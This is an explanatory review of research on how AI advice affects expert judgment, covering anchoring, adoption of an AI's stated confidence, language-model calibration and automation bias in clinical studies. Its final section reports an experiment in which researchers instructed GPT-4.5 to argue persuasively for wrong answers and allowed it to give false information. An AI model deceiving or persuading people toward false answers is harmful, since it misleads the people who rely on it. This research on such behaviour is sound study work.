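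Rastogi and colleagues also found that workers with 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than workers with 10 seconds. Collins notes that this result barely reached statistical significance. It can also be explained without anchoring, because someone with more time can form a better opinion of their own and has less need to follow the AI.

Researchers can separate anchoring from sensible use of the AI in three ways. They can vary whether the AI's number appears before or after the expert's own judgment, use a number the expert knows is worthless, or compare how far the expert moves toward the AI's number with the shift that would minimise error.

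### Showing the AI's number before or after the expert's own

People with the same evidence should reach the same answer, whichever piece they saw first. If the order changes their answers, they weighted the evidence wrongly in at least one order, although the difference alone doesn't show which.

*Bias by Necessity* (2026), a preprint, reports an experiment in which people saw a high or low number either before or after reading background information about the question. The numbers were not advice from an AI. Each estimate's score was its distance from the number divided by the true value's distance from the number, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The score averaged 0.51 when people saw the number first and 0.68 when they read the background information first.

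In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars saw an AI's output. Each radiologist checked the same 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. The AI gave a confidence percentage for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the output and could revise them.

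| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnoses that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked by the AI that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |

*Only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.

The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed it slightly more, whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy hardly improved. The differences are small and, with 11 people in one group and 8 in the other, could partly reflect who was in each group. Agreement is also high in both groups because most findings are absent from any given X-ray.

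The red triangles allow a sharper test. A confidence of 61% is hardly better evidence than 59%, but only the 61% comes with a triangle. At this threshold, the probability that a radiologist reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points in the group that saw the AI from the start, and by 11 points in the group that had made nearly all its diagnoses before any triangles appeared. Most of the 11-point jump must therefore have another cause, such as chance differences between the findings on either side of the threshold. The 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of the triangle's effect.

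This is fairly good evidence that an AI's display can influence experts more than its information warrants. But the radiologists had been warned that the percentages might not be ordinary probabilities, so some may have used the triangles to interpret them. A triangle is also a yes-or-no signal, and a numerical estimate might influence experts differently.

The triangles seem to have had less effect on findings that were critical to the animal's health. Among marked findings that were not critical, the group that saw the AI from the start reported 76% and the other group 65%. Among critical ones, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into critical findings, but the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the results.

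The radiologists who diagnosed first were reluctant to change their minds, revising only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses and about 5% of the diagnoses that disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so revising more could have made them more accurate. But they had some reason to be careful, because only 52% of the findings the AI marked were present, according to the majority of the radiologists who had labelled the images earlier.

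Earlier experiments with lay people also gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people followed wrong AI advice less often if they had answered first, and another in which the order made no detectable difference. *Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a planned laboratory experiment that will vary the order and whether people are warned about the AI's accuracy. Participants will make repeated forecasts in a task inspired by aviation, so the experiment could show whether the effect of order lasts once people have seen the AI make mistakes.

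### Using a number that people know is worthless

If people know that a number is worthless, any movement toward it is anchoring. *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports four experiments in which judges moved toward advice they had been told was useless. This remained true after the researchers accounted for how much the judges had meant to use the advice.

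The result complicates the usual finding that people discount advice. Someone who moves a little toward every number will give good advice too little weight and worthless advice too much. Anchoring on an AI's number might therefore partly offset an expert's distrust when the AI is accurate, but make the expert's estimate worse when it is not.

To test whether experts anchor on an AI's number, researchers could show a pathologist an AI's estimate and explain that it was made for a different tissue image. If the pathologist's own estimate still moved toward the AI's, the information in the AI's estimate could not be the reason. The dice experiment applied the same logic to experts, but without an AI.

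### Comparing movement with the best weight

Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 general practitioners (GPs) in the UK to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer for 20 hypothetical patients. The GPs then saw an estimate from QCancer, an algorithm built into software that British GPs use, and could revise their own.

The GPs' first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the algorithm's on average, and their final estimates were 6.4 points away. The average weight of advice (WOA) was 0.54, well above the 0.39 typical for advice from other people. But the GPs rarely settled near the midpoint between their first estimate and the algorithm's. They kept their first estimate in 29% of cases and adopted the algorithm's in 27%, and only 12% of WOA scores fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

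In an earlier interview study, experienced GPs said they ignored such an algorithm when it conflicted with their own judgment. Pálfi and colleagues found little sign of this. The GPs revised their estimates more when the algorithm's estimate was further from their own, by about 0.67 points for each additional point of difference, and this increase slowed only slightly for the largest differences. Half of the GPs had read how researchers developed and tested the algorithm, but this made no clear difference to how much they revised their estimates.

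Rosbach and colleagues, who ran the pathology study, describe the GPs' WOA of 0.54 as a moderate anchoring effect. But the GPs more likely gave the algorithm too little weight than too much. Pálfi and colleagues limited the patient descriptions almost entirely to facts that the algorithm also uses, so the GPs had almost no other evidence about the patients. The algorithm had also been tested on a large group of real patients. If its estimates were well calibrated, the best weight was probably close to 1. The best weight would be lower in a real consultation, where a GP can examine the patient and may have information that the algorithm doesn't use.

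The GPs' decisions changed less than their estimates. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that the GPs' inclination to refer a patient changed in 26% of cases, but their decision switched entirely in only 3%. A GP who raises a risk estimate from 10% to 20% may already have wanted to refer the patient.

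Lee and colleagues found a similar reluctance to revise estimates in two experiments on corporate credit ratings. The participants were 257 business students in South Korea, not credit professionals. Each rated 30 companies on a 20-point scale before and after seeing an AI's rating. The AI used the same information about each company as the students did but was more accurate.

The students accepted the AI's advice in about a third of cases. They were more likely to accept it when it was far from their first rating, but when they did, they moved a smaller share of the way toward it. Moving further would generally have helped. After the researchers accounted for experience with the task, students who moved all the way to the AI's rating ended up closer to the company's recorded rating than students who didn't move, by about 3.2 points in the experiment without last year's ratings and about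 2.2 points in the other. These comparisons are not fully controlled, because the students chose when to follow the AI. For half of the students, the AI took their first rating into account, which may have brought its advice closer to that rating.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the students anchored on their own first ratings. They also treat the company's previous-year rating, which students saw in the second experiment, as another anchor. The objection raised about AI advice applies here too, because a company's credit rating often changes little from one year to the next. Last year's rating is therefore good evidence, and students were right to use it. Favouring one's own estimate need not be anchoring either, as Harvey and Harries found with their mislabelled forecasts.

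The results for the GPs and the students fit Collins's view that people more often move too little toward an AI than too much. But both tasks favoured the AI, because the people had little or no information that it lacked. Experts who do have such information, as the radiologists sometimes did, can move too far toward an AI even if they give its estimate less than half the weight.

### Did the pathologists anchor on the AI?

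Rosbach and colleagues make the most direct claim that experts anchor on an AI's number. Pathology staff estimated tumour cells in the same 20 images twice, first without the AI and then with it. In each round, they estimated half of the images under a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Rosbach and colleagues base their claim on the regression weight of 0.44 for the AI's estimate, compared with 0.55 for the staff's own first estimate. A weight of 0.44 is not obviously too high. The AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's in 297 cases and further away in 234, which suggests that it was reasonable to give it considerable weight. Rosbach and colleagues themselves cite 0.5 as a rational weight for independent, well-intentioned advice.

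The long gap between the rounds creates another problem. The staff looked at each image again in the second round, and both their new estimate and the AI's depended on the true percentage of tumour cells, so the two would have been correlated even if nobody had seen the AI's number. For example, suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 20 points across images, and the errors of the first look, the second look and the AI each have a standard deviation of 15 points and are unrelated. The table compares the weights that Rosbach and colleagues found with the weights the same regression would give in this example if the AI's number stayed hidden.

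| Cases included | Own estimate, observed | AI, observed | Own estimate, AI hidden | AI, AI hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| AI closer to the truth | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| AI further from the truth | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

The hidden AI gets almost as much weight as the real one. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because a pathologist is likely to repeat some errors on a second look. If half of each error carries over, the hidden AI's weight across all cases falls from 0.39 to about 0.2. The pathologists surely made some use of the AI, but the regression cannot measure how much.

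The last two rows also weaken the evidence from the AI's poor predictions. When the AI was further from the truth than the staff, its number still had a weight of 0.30, but in the example about half of that weight appears even when no one sees the AI's number.

Besides giving a number, the AI also marked the cells it had detected and gave examples to explain its reasoning. A pathologist who raised their estimate after noticing tumour cells they had missed was using evidence from the image. The study neither establishes nor rules out anchoring in the strict sense.

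The weight staff gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without a time limit to 0.48 with the countdown, and the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Normalised reliance, which counts any change between rounds, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure rely on the AI to reduce mental effort, which strengthens anchoring. But the staff were also less accurate under time pressure when they worked alone, with an average error of 15.3 points instead of 13.6. An expert who knows that a hurried estimate is less reliable should give the AI more weight.

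More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Across four levels of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, normalised reliance fell by 0.06 per level. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that experienced pathologists may trust their own judgment more. Experienced pathologists may also give more consistent estimates when they see the same image twice, which would lower their reliance score even if they used the AI just as much. If they did rely on it less, this protected them from its errors but may also have led them to neglect good advice, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge.

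## Do people take over the AI's confidence as their own?

AI systems often give a confidence level with their answers, such as an 85% chance that a mole is malignant. An expert who sees this may keep their own diagnosis but become more or less sure of it. Weight of advice (WOA) doesn't measure such changes, so it missed the increased confidence of the students who kept their flight-distance estimates after seeing similar advice. Whether a change in confidence is an improvement depends on how often the expert and the AI are right when they are sure.

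### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often answers are right. Researchers cannot judge it from a single case, so they group many answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its hit rate, the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

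In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. The study did not involve AI, so its results show how confident such experts are before any adviser adds to their confidence.

| Stated chance that a statement is true | Share that were true | Gap in percentage points |
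|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 22 |
| 80% | 55% | 25 |
| 90% | 57% | 33 |
| 95% | 62% | 33 |

Friedman also reports that officials were right on 58% of the judgments they made with 90% confidence. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A group of 775 online workers who took one of the same surveys did about as badly, with 55% of their 80% judgments correct. Volunteers in a large forecasting tournament, who answered other questions, did much better, with 75% of their 80% judgments correct.

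The statements that officials rated as more likely were more often true. Psychologists call this ability to tell true statements from false ones "discrimination", and it is separate from calibration. But they were so overconfident that the average official had a mean squared error of 0.280, worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% every time. Two minutes of reading about earlier officials' overconfidence reduced the error from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely by making people more cautious.

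These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and considered judgments may be better. In a study that Friedman cites, Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts.

### Following the AI and trusting the result

An AI's stated confidence can change how often people follow its answer, how sure they are of their final answer, and how sure they are of later answers they give without it. These effects need separate tests, because one can be sensible while another is a mistake.

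It makes sense to follow a well-calibrated AI more often when its confidence is high. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which people did this, but their decisions often became no more accurate. One reason is that people also consider their own confidence, so they may reject correct advice when they are overconfident or accept wrong advice when they are underconfident. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) also found that people's own confidence strongly affected whether they accepted an AI's recommendation, regardless of the AI's stated accuracy.

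It can also be reasonable to adopt the AI's confidence in the final answer. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who adopts its answer and has no other evidence should be about 80% sure of it. But the AI's confidence is not evidence of that person's own accuracy, so it should not make them surer of answers they later give without the AI.

### The income-prediction experiment

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people take over an AI's confidence as their own. The participants were 270 US crowdworkers, not experts. They used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rated their confidence in each prediction from 51% to 100%. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone.

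The AI was right on 80% of its 40 questions and gave an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants gave their own answer to each question before they saw the AI's. The researchers then divided them among three arrangements:

- The AI advised, and the participant made the final decision.
- The participant and the AI each gave an answer, and the more confident one prevailed.
- The AI decided, and the participant only watched.

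Half of the participants in each arrangement learned after every question whether the answers were right. For each stage, the researchers measured the gap between a participant's average confidence in their own answers and the AI's 80.4%. The gap shrank once people worked with the AI, a change the researchers call confidence alignment. The table shows the reduction since the first stage, in standard deviations.

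| Participants | While working with the AI | Afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

Participants' confidence stayed closer to the AI's after the AI was gone, at least among those who got no feedback. Feedback weakened this alignment, probably because it showed people how often they were wrong. The three arrangements did not differ detectably, so an AI's confidence may affect people even when they don't use its advice.

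Participants' accuracy did not change significantly between stages and averaged 64% without the AI's help. During the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and raises their confidence from 70% to 75% widens the gap between their confidence and accuracy from 6 points to 11. Another 25 participants were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence improved their calibration.

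In the group that made the final decisions, average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points for first answers and 3.0 points for final answers. Participants ultimately agreed with the AI in 88% of cases, so most of this change may have been justified. Their confidence was closest to the AI's when they agreed with it.

Taking over the AI's confidence might also make people follow it less. Among these participants, those with worse calibration more often failed to adopt correct advice, but also adopted wrong advice less often. Li and colleagues suggest that a confident AI made them more sure of themselves and so less willing to change their answers. The finding is only a correlation, and people who were overconfident from the start would show the same pattern.

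The experiment's larger weakness is that it had no comparison group. Every participant saw the AI's confidence, and its average was always the same. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so anything that made them more confident, including practice, would have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues point out that some of the most confident participants became less confident, but this could be chance alone, because unusually high scores tend to fall the next time, as with the radiologists' repeated readings. A better test would show some people an AI with 60% confidence and others an AI with 80%, while keeping its answers the same.

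Receiving AI advice can itself make people more confident. In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people randomly assigned to receive advice gained more confidence in themselves than those who weren't. In another, where people could decline the advice, those who declined it gained more confidence. The first result is better evidence of cause because the assignment was random, but it shows the effect of receiving advice, not of the AI's stated confidence.

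### Why agreement can mislead

If an AI reaches the same answer as an expert, the expert has some reason to be more confident. How much more depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an expert is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 56% of questions and both are wrong on 6%. They therefore agree on 62% of questions, and their shared answer is right on 90% of those (56/62). The table compares this with cases where they share more errors.

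| Share of the AI's errors the expert also makes | How often they agree | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (unrelated errors) | 62% | 90% |
| 65% | 76% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% | 78% |

An expert who assumes their errors are unrelated to the AI's will be about 90% sure whenever the AI agrees with them. If they make all of the AI's errors too, they should be only 78% sure. Experts who share more errors with the AI also make this mistake more often, because they agree with it more often even though agreement should then count for less. The radiologists who read the same X-rays as the AI had this problem.

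An expert can also be overconfident before seeing the AI's estimate. Suppose a national security official is 90% sure of a judgment, but judgments of this kind are right 57% of the time. A well-calibrated AI with entirely separate evidence gives the same judgment an 80% chance. If both start from even odds, an official who combines the two stated probabilities will be 97% sure, but the real chance is about 84%. Adopting the AI's 80% would bring the official closer to the real chance.

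In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants became more confident in every task after consulting a panel of AI advisers. If the advisers rely on similar models or data, their agreement may be only slightly better evidence than one adviser's opinion.

### Evidence from practising clinicians

No study appears to have varied only the confidence level an AI shows practising experts in order to test whether they adopt it as their own. Nor does any seem to have tested whether experts carry that confidence over to later judgments made without the AI. Several studies of clinicians come close, but they mostly measure how AI assistance as a whole affects the clinicians' confidence.

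*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* comes closest to answering this question. When clinicians could see how confident the AI was, their own confidence averaged 7.82 for images on which it was confident and 7.69 for images on which it was uncertain, a statistically significant but tiny difference. In the previous phase, when the AI's confidence was hidden, the averages for the same two kinds of image were 7.54 and 7.47. About half of the difference was therefore there before clinicians saw the AI's confidence, perhaps because images that are easy for the AI are often easy for clinicians. The rest is too small to show that the clinicians adopted the AI's confidence.

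The source of advice can also affect experts' confidence. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were 0.32 points more confident on a seven-point scale when the researchers labelled the advice as coming from an AI rather than a human. Physicians from other specialties showed no significant difference.

Clinicians often keep their answer after seeing an AI's recommendations but become more confident in it. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes 140 assessments of lung scans. After seeing the AI's recommendations, radiologists changed which nodules they reported in 27 assessments, but their confidence in the nodules changed in 82 and rose in 75 of those. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of breast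 X-rays, radiology residents also changed their confidence more often than their classification (19.2% of readings versus 9.7%). However, the residents did not also reread the images without AI, so a second look alone might have made them more confident.

This fits how clinicians describe their use of AI. Many of those interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* saw AI as a "validator" for decisions they had already made. But with AI assistance, physicians and medical students in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* became only slightly more confident, and the dental students in *Impact of explainable artificial intelligence assistance on clinical decision-making* did not become more confident.

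### How well language models' confidence tracks accuracy

Adopting an AI's confidence does less harm if the AI is well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to answer questions or judge given answers, and to state the probability that they were correct. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right only 79% of the time.

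This 9-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on difficult logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises because confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

Different tests vary in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one whose difficulty they could control. A model had to guess the age at which someone of a given sex, who had reached at least a given age, would die. It also had to state the chance that its guess was within a set number of years of the correct age. The researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5%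 and 92.0%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average chance of being right was 54.2%. The other models had an average confidence of 66.5% and an average chance of being right of 52.8%. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be better calibrated.

The hard-easy effect matters to experts because they are likely to seek advice on questions they find hard. If these are also hard for the AI, its stated confidence will be least reliable on the questions where experts most need it. The effect may also explain part of the officials' overconfidence, if the survey questions were hard.

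Language models can also be more confident in an answer just because it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six models multiple-choice exam questions, each with a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They presented the same answer either as the model's earlier reply or as the user's. When the models gave a percentage, it averaged 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. The difference ranged from under 2 points for one model to 35 for another.

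The researchers did this with all four options for each question, which showed that a model could favour an answer it had not chosen. The result resembles Harvey and Harries's finding with forecasts labelled "yours", though the causes may differ. An expert who asks a chatbot how sure it is of its last answer may therefore get too high a number.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots often give no confidence level, so readers have to infer one from the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. The study tested 301 US lay people with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models.

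In the first experiment, participants read a question and the model's usual explanation, then estimated the chance that its answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, their estimates were mostly too high. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its set. Participants used to better performance would have had reason to expect higher accuracy.

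Readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and question selection cannot explain this so easily. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore held useful information that their explanations did not convey.

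In the second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Readers were more confident when it began with "I am sure" than with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident when it began with "I am not sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers can therefore take their confidence from the style of the text rather than from the model's own probabilities.

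Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence in these responses was better calibrated, and they were better at recognising wrong answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the model's. An expert might find one, but the experiments did not test this.

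## Do experts notice when the AI estimate is wrong?

Steyvers and colleagues found that lay readers could barely tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Experts know more, so they should find errors more easily. To test this, researchers plant errors in the output of a real or simulated AI system and see how many the experts catch.

### Mammograms with the wrong category

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category, and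 its group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were the most accurate, but they still chose the correct category less than half the time. Copying every suggestion would have given the correct category for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would get about 71% of those 40 right and the inexperienced about 62%. The inexperienced radiologists would do worse than copying because they rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and still missed most of the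 errors.

These figures compare correct suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so they don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 50% of the time on their own, the correct suggestions helped them as much as the wrong ones hurt. A radiologist may also give a wrong rating that differs from the AI's wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, is stricter and records automation bias only if the resident's answer matches the AI's incorrect one. Still, the wrong suggestions clearly influenced the radiologists somewhat. When the suggestions were too high, the inexperienced radiologists followed them more than the others did, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the two more experienced groups.

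In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked harmless features of the blood vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but experience again reduced the influence of wrong advice.

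### Physicians trained to question AI

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects physicians from an AI's errors. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictitious patients. They could consult ordinary references and could choose to read recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers offered half of the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors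 should be able to identify them.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three vignettes | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
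| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw differences are one group's average minus the other's, while the adjusted differences come from a statistical model. Adjusting increases the difference if the group with the flawed advice had characteristics that usually go with higher scores, which can easily happen by chance with 22 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference in the reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points and includes the raw difference, so the two figures don't conflict.

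Both figures probably understate how much a planted error lowered scores, because they average over all six vignettes. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, scores on those vignettes fell by about 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. Physicians who never looked at the recommendations could not be misled by them, so the effect was probably larger among those who did.

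The reasoning score also depends heavily on the final diagnosis, so the two rows of the table are not independent evidence that the errors did harm. In the registration that MedPath copied, the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points, while each plausible alternative or correct supporting finding earns one. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis only two.

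In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information harms diagnostic reasoning whatever its source. A physician who gets a wrong diagnosis from a colleague might do just as badly. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups had access to an AI and nobody received the same advice from a person.

To test whether the AI label adds to the harm from wrong advice, researchers would need to give other physicians the same recommendations and say that an experienced colleague wrote them. One group would get the version with errors and another the version without, since physicians might follow an AI more closely whether it is right or wrong. The label would add to the harm if errors lowered scores more when the advice was attributed to an AI, but if the drop was the same for both sources, the problem would be wrong advice in general. Testing whether flawed AI advice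 is worse than none would require a separate group that gets no advice.

The objection is about what caused the lower scores. They are serious whatever the cause, because many of these physicians missed errors that their training should have helped them find. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with a similar design, tested whether warnings help.

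### How often wrong advice overturns a right judgment

In the pathology study, the rate of negative consultations, where a right first estimate became wrong after the AI's advice, was 7%. Rosbach and colleagues note that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found similar rates, 6% to 11%, across several medical fields. But the studies in that review mostly covered decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involved images, so the similarity is weak evidence of how easily AI misleads experts.

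The negative consultation rate is the product of three quantities: how often the AI is wrong, how often the expert was initially right in those cases, and how often the expert then gives way. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and experts are initially right in 80% of those. If they give way 44% of the time, the rate is 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.44, or about 7%. If the AI is instead wrong in 50% of cases, and experts are again initially right in 80% of those, they produce the same 7% by giving way only 18% of the time. Two groups can therefore have the same rate even when one is much better at resisting wrong advice.

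Counting only the cases in which the machine was wrong avoids part of this problem. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, but choosing among several BI-RADS categories is a different task, and some of their wrong ratings were unrelated to the AI.

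Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong output from decision-support systems made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. If this is a relative increase, someone who would be wrong 30% of the time would be wrong about 38% of the time after seeing the wrong output.

### From planted errors to real harm

Researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to study. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions on 30% of the test mammograms, and Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the vignettes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the mammography results don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. An AI in actual use may be wrong far less often. Whether it does harm overall depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

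For example, suppose an expert working alone is right in 80% of the cases the AI gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. With the AI's advice, these figures become 90% and 50%. Correct advice therefore raises the expert's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The table shows the result for 1,000 cases.

| AI error rate | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes added | Net effect |
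|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 15 | 80 fewer mistakes |
| 25% | 75 | 75 | No change |
| 30% | 70 | 90 | 20 more mistakes |
| 50% | 50 | 150 | 100 more mistakes |

The expert is equally easy to mislead in every row, but the AI does good in the first and harm in the last two. It helps as long as its error rate is below

gain from correct advice / (gain from correct advice + loss from wrong advice)

which here is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. An experiment with a 50% error rate could show a large drop in accuracy even for an AI that would prevent many mistakes in practice.

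The calculation needs the expert's unaided accuracy, which the trial of the 44 physicians didn't measure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did measure it. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

Two things could change the result in the example. First, experts may check less carefully when the AI is rarely wrong. If their accuracy on wrong advice fell from 50% to 20%, an AI with a 5% error rate would add 30 mistakes, but it would still prevent 65 more than it added. Second, some mistakes do more harm than others. With the original figures, the 15 added mistakes would outweigh the 95 prevented ones if each did more than about six times as much harm.

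The third is that real errors probably fall on different cases from planted ones. An AI often fails on hard cases, and experts may get many of those wrong without it. If they would have been right on 60% of them, they lose 10 percentage points by falling to 50%, compared with 30 if they would have been right on 80%. Planted errors can exaggerate the harm if they fall on cases that experts would usually get right, but they can also understate it if they are easier to spot than the AI's real errors.

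### An adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people who use the same AI repeatedly learn to distrust it after several mistakes. They ran four experiments with lay participants. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

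They then discussed five of the questions in text chats with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and answered them again. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to give false information. In the first four chats, it argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each chat. The fifth chat was about a question the participant had been unsure of, and the model always argued against their first answer.

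The table shows how often participants adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| Model's record in the first four chats | First chat | Fourth chat | Fifth chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

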